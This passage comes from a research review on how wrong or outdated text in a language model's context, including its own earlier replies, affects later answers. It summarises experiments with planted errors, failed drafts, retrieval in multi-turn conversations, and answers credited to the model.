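| Gemma 2 9B | 70 | 90 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58 | 65 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67 | 83 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 80 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 72 | 77 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87 | 90 | 94 |

Nam and colleagues summarise these results by saying that more than 75% of wrong choices repeat the error in the context, but that holds for every model only after ten repeats. Each question has three wrong options, so a model that ignored the history and picked a wrong option at random would match the planted one a third of the time. The 45% for Gemma 2 2B is not far above that, but the 94% after five repeats clearly is. All these figures cover only the questions that the model answered wrongly, so none of them is a copying rate.

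Few users would ask the same question ten times without comment. Ten identical exchanges also look like the worked examples people put in a prompt to show a model what to do, so some of the increase may come from the model following that pattern. But even one planted mistake lowered accuracy in three of the models, by 10–42% depending on the model, averaged over six sets of questions. Five mistakes lowered it by 24–62%.

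Nam and colleagues found that a planted error made models fail even questions they had reliably answered without it. Accuracy on each question before planting was only weakly correlated with accuracy afterward. Larger commercial models were affected too. On 43 problems about shapes, a wrong answer in the assistant's earlier turns lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. In a coding test, five wrong replies lowered accuracy by 36%, though the researchers had chosen problems that each model had failed on its first try.

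Planted text can affect a model's answers even when it is correct. For five programming problems, the researchers planted unusual solutions that worked. One solved a puzzle about the letters a, b and c by listing the answer for each of their six possible orders. After such a solution appeared five times as its own reply, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts at three of the five problems. Without the planted solution, it wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those three. Models seem to become more likely to repeat whatever the history contains, which is harmful when it contains an error.

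### Errors that cause new errors

Sinha and colleagues studied self-conditioning with a running-total task. Copying an old answer is rarely the problem in this task, because every turn adds a new number. Each turn is scored on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old mistake carried forward isn't counted again.

The largest models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at the hundredth turn when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose.

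However, the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate when every earlier total was wrong as when none was. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps didn't prevent the wrong totals from lowering their accuracy. When the researchers deleted the steps from earlier replies and left only the totals, those models stopped writing steps, so their new replies resembled the old ones in format too.

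Sinha and colleagues also looked for a similar effect in more realistic work. They read descriptions of failed attempts at three tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating mistakes, and an agent that can't do a step will also fail at it repeatedly.

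### A whole failed solution

A planted number gives a model little to build on. In their work on contextual drag, Cheng and colleagues instead used complete failed solutions to problems in maths, science, code and puzzles. They chose problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time, and put the models' failed attempts in the user's message as drafts. The results therefore concern wrong text in the context generally, rather than earlier replies in particular.

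The researchers tested 11 models, with 16 attempts at each problem. On ten hard problems from AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, a single wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%. Even with five attempts, its chance of getting at least one correct answer fell from 83% to 40%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one attempt in 160, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8%. On 13 problems from AIME 2025, GPT-5's accuracy fell by about six points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about four.

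Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, which fits the programming result from Nam and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B try to improve its own answers over several rounds, using each answer as the draft for the next, and its accuracy gradually declined. Taking the most common answer from independent attempts raised its accuracy, so in this case the model did better without seeing its previous work.

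To find out what the models were taking from the drafts, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 by using each of four numbers once. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where they join. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other by adding, removing or relabeling points.

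Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the draft answer is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which equals 25. A model that answers (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) has changed one operation, so the distance is 1, and its answer is correct. A small distance therefore suggests that the draft influenced the answer, but the answer may still be correct.

By this measure, the models' attempts were closer to the wrong draft when they were given it than when they weren't, even after Cheng and colleagues removed a line from the instructions that had allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft. Accuracy on these puzzles also fell sharply, for example from 76% to 33% for Qwen3-8B. Together, these results suggest that the models often kept the structure of the failed attempt when they needed a different one.

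### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If models follow wrong drafts only because they don't notice the mistakes, a warning should solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues tested this by stating repeatedly in the prompt that the draft's final answer was incorrect. Separately, they looked at the runs without a warning in which the model itself had judged the draft to be wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ten AIME 2024 problems.

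| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 76.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |

The label recovered about half of the loss for Nvidia's Nemotron models and less for Qwen3-32B. It made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it. The figures for each model aren't very reliable because there were only ten problems, but all five models scored lower with a labelled draft than with no draft.

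The last column needs more care because it includes only runs in which the model identified the draft as wrong. A model is more likely to identify the mistake in a problem it handles well, so these runs would probably have gone better than average anyway. This may partly explain why the Nemotron models scored above the no-draft level. It also makes the GPT-OSS-20B result more striking, because even in these runs the model did much worse than with no draft.

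Labels worked better on some other tasks. In the Game of 24, they raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 42% to 74%, close to its 78% without a draft, although its solutions still resembled the draft. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of six models did better with a labelled draft than with none, as expected, because the label rules out one option. All six still lost accuracy on a harder multiple-choice science test, even though the label ruled out an option there too.

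### Notes and reasoning that contradict the record

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied statements that were true when the model wrote them and became false later. Their agent had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. The first message listed the locked files. After that, a background program sometimes locked or unlocked a file and announced which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The full history stayed in context, so the agent could always work this out.

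The researchers found points where an earlier reply correctly described a file as unlocked, and then had the program lock the file. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its earlier notes were in the context, and in 10 of 75 when the context contained only its commands and the program's messages. The outdated notes made the model less responsive to newer evidence, but keeping a note that correctly described a file as locked reduced wrong moves from 19 to 3. Letting the model reason before acting helped with outdated notes, though it still moved the locked file in 21 of 75 cases.

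In a further experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi had the model reason about two histories that were identical except that one file started out locked in the first and unlocked in the second. They then gave the model the first history together with its reasoning about the second.

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but with the swapped reasoning it did so in 43 of 114 cases. That is almost as often as when the history also recorded the file as unlocked (45 cases). With the swapped reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 41 of 104 cases whether the history recorded it as locked or unlocked. With the swapped reasoning in place, the recorded state of the lock hardly affected what the models did.

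The models seem to have followed the plan reached in the swapped text, rather than just reading the state of the lock from it. When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one case. The planted text was part of the reply in progress, like the opening "No" in the snowballing study, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning from an earlier turn would have as much influence.

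The result was less general when the program had switched the lock once before the decision. Mouseli and Moayedi found that swapped reasoning still led Qwen3-8B to move the locked file in 39 of 122 cases, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 12 of 303 cases with swapped reasoning and 7 with its own. That model rarely moved the file in these cases even when it was allowed to, so the swap could make little difference.

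### Where planted errors do little harm

Reasoning before answering protects models in some of these experiments but not in others. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B was unaffected by wrong running totals, but a failed solution cut its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems from 55.6% to 30.6%. One difference is that the model can easily redo a sum of numbers from a dictionary, but not a hard maths problem. The instructions for the maths problems also made the model work through the draft before writing its own solution. Reasoning may help most when the model can easily reach the answer without the planted text.

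This could also explain the mixed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It always solved the AIME 2024 problems without a draft, and lost only five points when Cheng and colleagues gave it a wrong one. But on Nam and colleagues' problems about shapes, it was one of three commercial models that lost an average of 37%. That test limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens, which may have left it less room to check the planted answer, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

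A few weak models did slightly better with a wrong draft. On 16 problems from another maths competition, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 22.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 7.4% for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their accuracy was already low, so it had little room to fall, and a stronger model's failed attempt may have contained some useful steps.

The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that were difficult for open-weight models and took the drafts from those models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved most of the problems easily, so they had to reject a weaker model's mistakes on questions they could already answer. They might be less resistant to their own mistakes on problems they solve only half the time, which this experiment didn't test.

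## Questions about a passage that stays in the context

A model may repeat a wrong total in a maths problem partly because the sum is difficult. When the user supplies a document that contains the answer, the model only has to look it up. In the bridge example, the passage is still in the context five questions after the user first asks about the opening date. Researchers studied this kind of exchange, called conversational question answering, before today's chat models existed.

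### Human-written and model-written histories

QuAC is a set of such conversations between pairs of people. One person asked questions about a topic without seeing the passage, and the other answered by selecting parts of it. To test a model on the fifth question, researchers would give it the passage, the first four questions and the answers the person had selected. Researchers call this gold history because "gold" is their term for reference answers. In real use, a model has no reference answers, so its history contains its own answers, including the wrong ones.

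*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of history on four systems of the time. Each system either copied its answer word for word from the passage or reported that the passage didn't contain one. The first three columns of scores are F1, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer. For the last column, people held 1,446 new conversations with the systems and checked the answers against the passages.

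| System | Gold history | Own answers as history | Own answers, questions repaired | Correct in live conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 82.6 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 81.0 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 87.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 87.9 |

Every system did worse when it read its own answers, by between 6.5 and 15.3 points. Gold history also gave a misleading ranking. It put GraphFlow ahead of BERT, but GraphFlow lost the most when it read its own answers, and it was right less often than BERT in live conversations. ExCorD's lead over HAM almost disappeared in live conversations.

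Some of the drop occurred because the stored questions no longer fitted the conversation, not because systems were misled. In one example, the person asks for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, learns that it was "Punch in the Face", and then asks how it fared. If the system has instead replied that the passage doesn't give the answer, "it" refers to nothing. Li, Gao and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid in ways like this. For about a sixth of those, or 4% of all questions, the correct answer had changed. That alone could account for up to four of the 6.5 points that ExCorD lost.

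For the column of repaired questions, a program looked for dangling references and put the missing name back in. Scores barely changed, even though the program caught 72% of the questions that needed repair, so unclear pronouns probably explain little of the drop. Apart from the questions that stayed invalid, there are two likely causes. The systems may have been misled by their own wrong answers, or they may have missed the help that correct answers give, such as showing which part of the passage the conversation has reached. Running the same questions with the earlier answers blanked out would distinguish between these two causes.

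### A model-written text against a retrieved one

A wrong answer in the history usually concerns a different question, so it competes with the passage only indirectly. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) sets up a direct conflict between two texts about the same question. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

For each question in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, researchers had a model write a short background text and a search program fetch the best-matching passage from Wikipedia. Both texts were about 100 words long. The model then answered the question twice, once from each text alone. The researchers kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its text and exactly one of the two answers was correct. Finally, they gave the model both texts in random order and asked the question again.

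On Natural Questions, GPT-4 was right 91.3% of the time when the correct answer was in the generated text, and 17.7% of the time when it was in the retrieved passage. It had answered all the questions in the second group correctly from the retrieved passage alone, so adding the generated text made it fail on most of them. No model scored above 22.2% on the second group in either collection.

Poor search results don't explain this preference. The study measures it as (g − r)/(g + r), where g is the share of answers that match the generated text and r is the share that match the retrieved passage. The value ranges from −1, when the model always follows the retrieved passage, to 1, when it always follows the generated text. On questions that only the retrieved passage answered correctly, Llama 2 7B scored about 0.50 with the usual search program and 0.47 with the collection's own reference passage.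 At 0.47, 73% of the answers that matched either text matched the generated one.

The researchers tested three explanations:

- **Agreement with memorised knowledge.** A model might prefer generated text because it repeats what the model already believes. The preference remained strong when the generated text contradicted the model's memorised knowledge, so this isn't the main cause.
- **Similarity to the question.** Generated texts resembled the question more closely than retrieved ones did, and the preference was stronger where the difference in resemblance was larger.
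- **Completeness.** Search software cuts documents into pieces, often in the middle of a thought, while a generated text is complete. Models tended to favour the complete text.

In these experiments, a model with no other way to choose would also do best by always following the generated text. Where GPT-4's two answers conflicted, the generated text was right for 1,120 of 1,883 questions from Natural Questions and 1,712 of 2,393 from TriviaQA. Nothing required the model to answer from the retrieved passage, whereas the words "according to the passage" require this in the bridge example.

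Both texts were background material in a single prompt, and neither had an assistant label, so the experiment can't show whether models trust a text more because it appears as their own reply. It does show that models can prefer a generated text without that label. An earlier reply will often have the same advantages as the generated texts, since the model wrote it to answer a question and it is not cut off partway through. Models preferred generated texts to the retrieved passage even when another model had written them, though the preference was usually stronger for their own. The models tested are old. Also, an earlier reply that consists only of "1934" would have little of the fluency that seems to have helped the generated texts.

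### When the passage comes and goes

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation instead of keeping one document in the context. Their software searches a collection before each reply and adds the passages it finds, so the passage that settles a question may be missing when the model answers.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into conversations like those in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, with a search at every turn. Each question needed facts from several passages. They tested ten models with seven search methods. On average across the models and search methods, F1 was 5.1 points lower in split conversations than with the full prompt when the search used all the user's messages so far, and 7.1 points lower when it used only the latest message.

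For six of the methods, they also recorded which needed passages the searches found. With the full prompt, a single search found 56.7% of them. The table gives the figures for split conversations.

| Text used for each search | Found by the last search (%) | Found by any search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the user's messages so far | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| The latest message only | 43.2 | 61.0 |

Most of the passages that the last search missed had not turned up in any earlier search either. The passages that no search found make up 44% of the needed passages in the first row and 39% in the second. When a model answers wrongly without one of these passages, it isn't overriding the passage, because it never saw it.

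Subtracting one column from the other gives the passages that an earlier search found and the last one didn't. These are 4.5% of the needed passages when the search used all the messages and 17.8% when it used only the latest. What happens to them depends on how the software builds the prompt. In Handa and Azad's notation, the reply at turn t is

a_t = LLM(H_t, r_t)

where H_t is the conversation so far and r_t is the set of passages retrieved for that turn. H_t contains the messages and replies but not the earlier passages. If the software follows this formula, a passage found at the second turn is gone by the fourth unless the search finds it again.

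In one of their examples, a user wants to know when a certain *Real Housewives* television series started and reveals the details gradually. At the second turn, the search finds passages about the New York and Atlanta series. Llama 3.3 70B mentions both starting dates and answers with the one for New York. At the fourth turn, the user explains that the series is set in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL broadcasts. The search finds a passage about WEKL but nothing about either series. The model works out that the city is Atlanta and gives the correct date, 7 October 2008. Unless it had memorised the date, it must have taken it from its second reply. Blanking that reply would have removed the only copy of the date from the context.

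Handa and Azad point out that searching with the latest message found more of the needed passages over the whole conversation, yet gave worse answers. They conclude that models have trouble combining evidence from different turns, but the formula suggests that at least some of the loss occurred simply because the passages had left the context. The last search found fewer of the needed passages with this method, as we would expect if that search matters most.

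Cases where the evidence is present but the model doesn't use it are the hardest to isolate. The researchers compared 54,876 pairs of runs, one with the full prompt and one with a split conversation, where both runs retrieved every needed passage. F1 still fell from 73.7 with the full prompt to 62.1 with the split conversation. The loss ranged from 4 points for Gemma 4 31B to 19 for Qwen3-14B. But a conversation could qualify by retrieving one passage at the second turn and another at the fourth, so some of the evidence may no longer have been in the context when the model gave its final answer. The pairs also make up only a quarter of the total, and few of them involve the questions that need the most passages. The researchers didn't vary the model's earlier replies, so the 11.6-point drop can't be attributed to those replies.

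A further test suggests that those replies weren't the main problem for some of the systems. The user ended the conversation by restating every detail, and the software searched with that restatement. This recovered 92–123% of the loss with the three search methods that pick out names or keywords before searching, even though all the earlier replies were still in the context. It recovered 7–39% with the other four methods, whose searches depend more on exact wording. The scoring is generous, because it counts the best answer in each conversation and the restatement gives the model another try. Even so, scores would be unlikely to return to the full-prompt level if the earlier replies strongly affected the model's answers by themselves.

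### Faithfulness in later turns

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) uses more natural conversations, in which people talked to a working retrieval system about Wikipedia articles, personal finance, government services and technical manuals. The 110 conversations average 7.7 turns. The best search method found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but only 47% for later ones, even after a model had rewritten each later question so that it made sense on its own.

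Including the conversation history in a search can make the results worse. When the researchers sent the search program the whole conversation, it often returned the same passages again, and sending only the user's latest message worked better. Handa and Azad found that the whole conversation worked better for six of their seven search methods. This is probably because all the messages in a split conversation describe one question, while the people in MTRAG moved on to new ones. An outdated history can therefore lead to a wrong answer without any conflict in the model, by keeping the right passage from reaching it.

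Katsis and colleagues also gave nine models the correct passages directly, so the models didn't have to search for them. Almost all the models still scored lower on later questions than on opening ones. Their own mistakes can't be the cause, because the history contained few or none. The people who created the conversations corrected the system's replies on 92% of turns as they went, which makes MTRAG another gold-history test. Later questions may be harder, since some refer back to earlier ones, and the benchmark has no single-turn version of each question to compare with.

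Questions that the documents can't answer may be the most revealing. Most of the models did much worse on these because they gave an answer when the correct response was "I don't know". Two of the smaller Llama models did better, but only because they responded "I don't know" too often, even when the passages held the answer. The unanswerable questions came with no passages, so any answer had to come from the conversation or from memorised knowledge, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

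In one part of SemEval-2026 Task 8, a public competition built on MTRAG, 26 teams had to answer the last question of each conversation from the passages supplied. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, in which seven models each wrote an answer and GPT-4o-mini chose the one that the passages supported best. The entry scored 0.783 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines faithfulness with similarity to a reference answer. The strongest baseline, a single model, scored 0.639.

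The winners also reported a flaw in the test. All 97 unanswerable questions, out of 507, came with no passages, so a program could identify them without reading anything. The winners' program answered them with a fixed sentence saying it had no answer. On the 285 fully answerable questions, its seven models together scored 0.785 and the best single model scored 0.782, so most of the advantage over that model must have come from the other questions. Bondarenko and colleagues recommend adding irrelevant passages to the unanswerable questions, as a real search would. This would also better test whether models reuse earlier replies, because a model might be most likely to do so when the passages look relevant but don't contain the answer.

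### Asking the same question again

Earlier replies do not always strongly influence later ones. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, found that some models that had once answered from a passage did not keep giving that answer. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on passages containing a false statement, for example that the BBC develops macOS. They kept only the cases in which a model rejected the passage's answer for another, usually the true one.

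The researchers used two methods to get the model to give the passage's answer at first. One added a plain instruction after the passage, and the other added text that a program had selected for its effect on the model. They then asked the same question a second and a third time, leaving the passage and the added text in the first message. The table shows how often the model still gave the passage's answer, counting only conversations in which it had done so at first with both methods.

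| Model | Added text: second time (%) | Added text: third time (%) | Instruction: second time (%) | Instruction: third time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 16 | 81 | 97 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 87 | 78 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32 | 31 | 52 | 68 |

With the added text, Llama dropped the passage's answer in more than four-fifths of conversations. It often said its first answer was wrong and then gave the true fact. In the bridge example, the model would answer 1931, then change its answer to 1937 when the user asked again. It relied on memorised knowledge even though both the passage and its own earlier reply supported the first answer.

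Llama didn't always repeat its most recent answer either. With the instruction, it gave the passage's answer more often the third time than the second. So in at least 16% of these conversations, it gave a different answer the second time and returned to the passage's answer the third time.

The two methods give very different results, so there is no single rate at which these models revert. An instruction to follow the document still applies when the user asks again, whereas the program selected the other text only for its effect on the first answer. When Ho and colleagues also selected the text for its effect on the repeated question, Llama kept the passage's answer in 46 of 48 conversations where it had previously reverted. In a control with the same amount of extra searching, all aimed at the first answer, Llama kept it in 7.

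The cases were chosen because the model resisted the passage, so reversion should be much rarer with ordinary documents. Asking again may also suggest that the user doubts the first answer. And since the questions weren't about what the passage said, a model that went back to Apple as the developer of macOS was correcting a false statement. Still, the experiment shows that a change of answer between turns isn't enough evidence that the conversation caused it, because the new answer may be one the model already had.

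### Changing only the earlier answer

A direct test would keep the passage and the question the same and change only the earlier answer. *When History Helps and Hurts* comes close, but uses video and sound instead of text. In one of its tasks, the user asks a question about a clip, then later sends a new clip and asks the model to answer the same question about it. The model's earlier answer is out of date because the new clip changes the right answer.

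The researchers changed these conversations in two separate ways, by neutralising the outdated answer and by restating the question in the last message. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to about 1,250 open questions.

| Model | Unchanged | Outdated answer neutralised | Question restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 81.8 | 79.1 | 95.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 92.6 |
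| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 84.1 | 71.0 | 96.4 |

Neutralising the outdated answer raised one model's score by half a point and lowered another's by 13 points. It corrected between 13% and 23% of each model's errors, but it also made some correct answers wrong. The old answer may have helped by indicating what the question was or what kind of answer the user wanted. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, neutralising it lowered all three models' scores.

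Restating the full question in the last message, together with the evidence, worked much better, even though the outdated answer stayed in the conversation. All three models came within about a point of the accuracy they had when given only the new clip and the question, so the outdated answer did almost no harm.

A planted wrong number did far more harm to Qwen3-8B on maths problems, but it was presented as the answer to the same problem the user was asking about, and the last message didn't repeat the problem. In the video task, the old answer was about a different clip. The bridge example shares features with both tasks. The user repeats the question in full, but the passage is several turns back and the earlier reply contains a claim about it. The earlier reply would probably do more harm here than in the video task, particularly in a long conversation, but less than in the maths problems,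 because looking up a date is easier than solving a problem again. One could test this by running the bridge question with 1931, 1934 or a neutral sentence as the earlier reply and keeping everything else the same.

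## Whether it matters who wrote the earlier reply

A model that repeats 1934 from an earlier reply about the bridge may do so just because the year is in the context, or because the year appears there as the model's own answer. In the first case, the wrong year would mislead the model just as much if it appeared in a user's message or a search result. In the second, developers might reduce the harm just by changing how they present the reply to the model.

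The author of a text can mean the model that produced it, the role it is labeled with in the transcript, or the writer named in the prompt. These usually match, but an experimenter can make them differ. For example, GPT-5.1 might receive a reply that GPT-4o-mini wrote, under the assistant label, with a note from the user crediting it to a third model.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether a model is more likely to keep an answer when the transcript shows it. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and was right about three-quarters of the time. A second user message then invited it to change its answer. The transcript still showed the first answer in half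 of the runs. In the other half, the researchers replaced it with "xx" and told the model so. They kept their own record of the first answers, so they could still count how often the second choice differed.

The second message also included advice from another model, which the researchers had invented. This adviser, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, recommended the same answer, the opposite answer or nothing. Across all combinations of advice and accuracy, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The table breaks these averages down by the kind of advice. The 12% was calculated from the other figures.

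| Advice | Changed, first answer visible (%) | Changed, first answer hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite answer | 39.2 | 85.0 |
| No recommendation | 0 | about 12 |
| Same answer | 0 | near 0 |

Most of the difference comes from cases where the adviser disagreed. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden are due to random sampling. But showing the answer also raised Gemma's probability for its first choice by about 21 percentage points, even though a model's own answer contains no new information about the city.

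Sticking to the first answer wasn't always a mistake. When that answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice, and its confidence in its first choice fell about 30 points below an ideal reasoner's. When the answer was visible, its confidence was only about 9 points too high. Showing the answer hurt the accuracy of Gemma's confidence most when it received no advice. Its confidence was then 21 points too high, compared with almost exactly right when the answer was hidden.

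Three other models also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible. The difference was 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15 for GPT-4o and 25 for o1-preview. When the adviser disagreed, however, visibility made little difference for GPT-4o, which changed its answer in 84% of cases with the answer visible and 88% with it hidden.

### Copying, and answers credited to another model

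A model that simply copied any answer in the transcript would also change its answer less often when that answer was visible. To check for this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer, and replaced its first answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it was using the question as well as the earlier answer, not blindly copying. But it still kept the wrong number about a quarter of the time, so a planted error could have some influence. One of the three kinds of advice favoured the wrong number, which may account for some of these cases.

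In another version, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the context. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden, about the same difference as before. This experiment is the closest of these to the bridge example, because the model could have looked up the answer instead of relying on its first choice. However, finding one city among 400 isn't trivial, and Gemma was right only 76% of the time.

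In the last version, the second message told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma measurably more likely to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favors its earlier answer to stay consistent with itself, and that an earlier answer from another source has no such effect.

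A less striking explanation is that the new message also said the other model's accuracy was unknown. Gemma is right about three-quarters of the time on these questions, so an answer it treats as its own is much better evidence than one from a model of unknown accuracy. Ignoring the other model's answer could therefore be good judgement rather than a bias towards its own answers. Telling Gemma that the other model was right 75% of the time would help to distinguish these explanations.

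### Crediting an argument to the model

Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it abandon an answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The same model then answered each question in a new session. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again, either leaving the argument anonymous or saying that the model had written it in an earlier session. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned.

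| Model | Anonymous argument | Credited to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |

Every model gave way more often when the note named that model as the argument's author, by 7.1 points on average. Naming any author might have had some of this effect, because the comparison argument had no stated author. Still, the stated author mattered more consistently than the real one. When Nikeghbal and colleagues replaced a model's own anonymous arguments with anonymous arguments from other models, models gave way 1.6 points less often on average, though some gave way more often.

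These results fit with those for Gemma 3, although models keep their answers in one case and change them in the other. In *Who Flips?*, the credited argument contradicts an answer the model has just given, so the model can't be consistent with both of its own statements.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, compared several named authors directly. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded where each model placed itself on a seven-point scale. Then they presented the dilemma again with a statement that the previous answer had been some other point on the scale. The statement credited that answer to the model, the user or another AI. The researchers counted how often the model then gave the planted position more probability than its real first choice. In three of the models, the credit made a large difference:

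| Model | Credited to the model (%) | Credited to the user (%) | Credited to another AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 61 |

In the other five models, the gap between a position credited to the model and the same position credited to another AI ranged from 5 points (GPT-5.4) to 27 points (Qwen3.7 Max). Wang and Koch call these five the newer models, but the division isn't strictly by date, since Phi-4, from 2024, is in the newer group and DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, is in the older one. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is more convincing because both come from one developer, and it shows a very large reduction in the gap.

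The researchers also varied the wording on 20 of the dilemmas. GPT-4o adopted the planted position 81% of the time when the prompt included "Note that your previous answer was" followed by that position. Without "your", it did so 13% of the time, so a single word can account for most of the effect. Qwen3.7 Max responded to "your" even without "Note that", and the two GPT-5.4 models responded to neither.

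Wang and Koch tested the effect of the credited author only on moral dilemmas, which have no answer to look up, so these percentages may not apply to questions about a passage. In a different experiment, they found that models moved towards a suggested moral position more readily when it was close to their own, but this pattern mostly disappeared with 17 factual questions.

### Repeating a false step outside the model's reasoning

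The largest effects of a role label come from an experiment on reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the reasoning a model had written while solving a problem. They kept the problems on which the model continued without objecting, then asked it to audit its reasoning. In other runs, just before this request, they repeated the false step word for word as a user's message, as a calculator's output, or in a system message that labelled it as memory.

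The models then named and rejected the false step much more often. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, where it ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. In maths problems, for example, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the false step when it was only in the model's reasoning, but did so in 26 of 30 problems when the memory message repeated it.

The original step stayed in the reasoning and the new message added a second copy, so this isn't a pure role swap. The copy might help just by pointing to the right place. Chen, Su and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 72B on maths problems, and also tried other ways of marking the claim.

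| How the false step appeared | Model rejected it (%) |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 16.7 |
| Repeated within the reasoning | 23.3 |
| Repeated in brackets, with no role | 33.3 |
| Repeated in a system message with a nonsense label | 30.0 |
| Repeated as a user's message | 43.3 |
| Repeated in a system message labelled as memory | 70.0 |

Repetition alone made little difference. The system role also made little difference, since the system message with a nonsense label did no better than plain brackets. For this model, most of the gain seems to come from calling the claim a memory, and some from separating it from the surrounding text. The researchers call the failure to self-correct an artefact of role labels, which is a broader claim than these figures support.

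The gain was also in what the models wrote about the error, rather than in their answers. Qwen2.5 72B reached the correct final answer in 76.7% of problems when the false step was only in its reasoning, usually without mentioning the mistake, and in 80.0% with the memory message. Llama's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, although with 30 problems this could be chance. Explicitly rejecting the error would help someone checking the reasoning, but these results give no reason to expect more correct answers.

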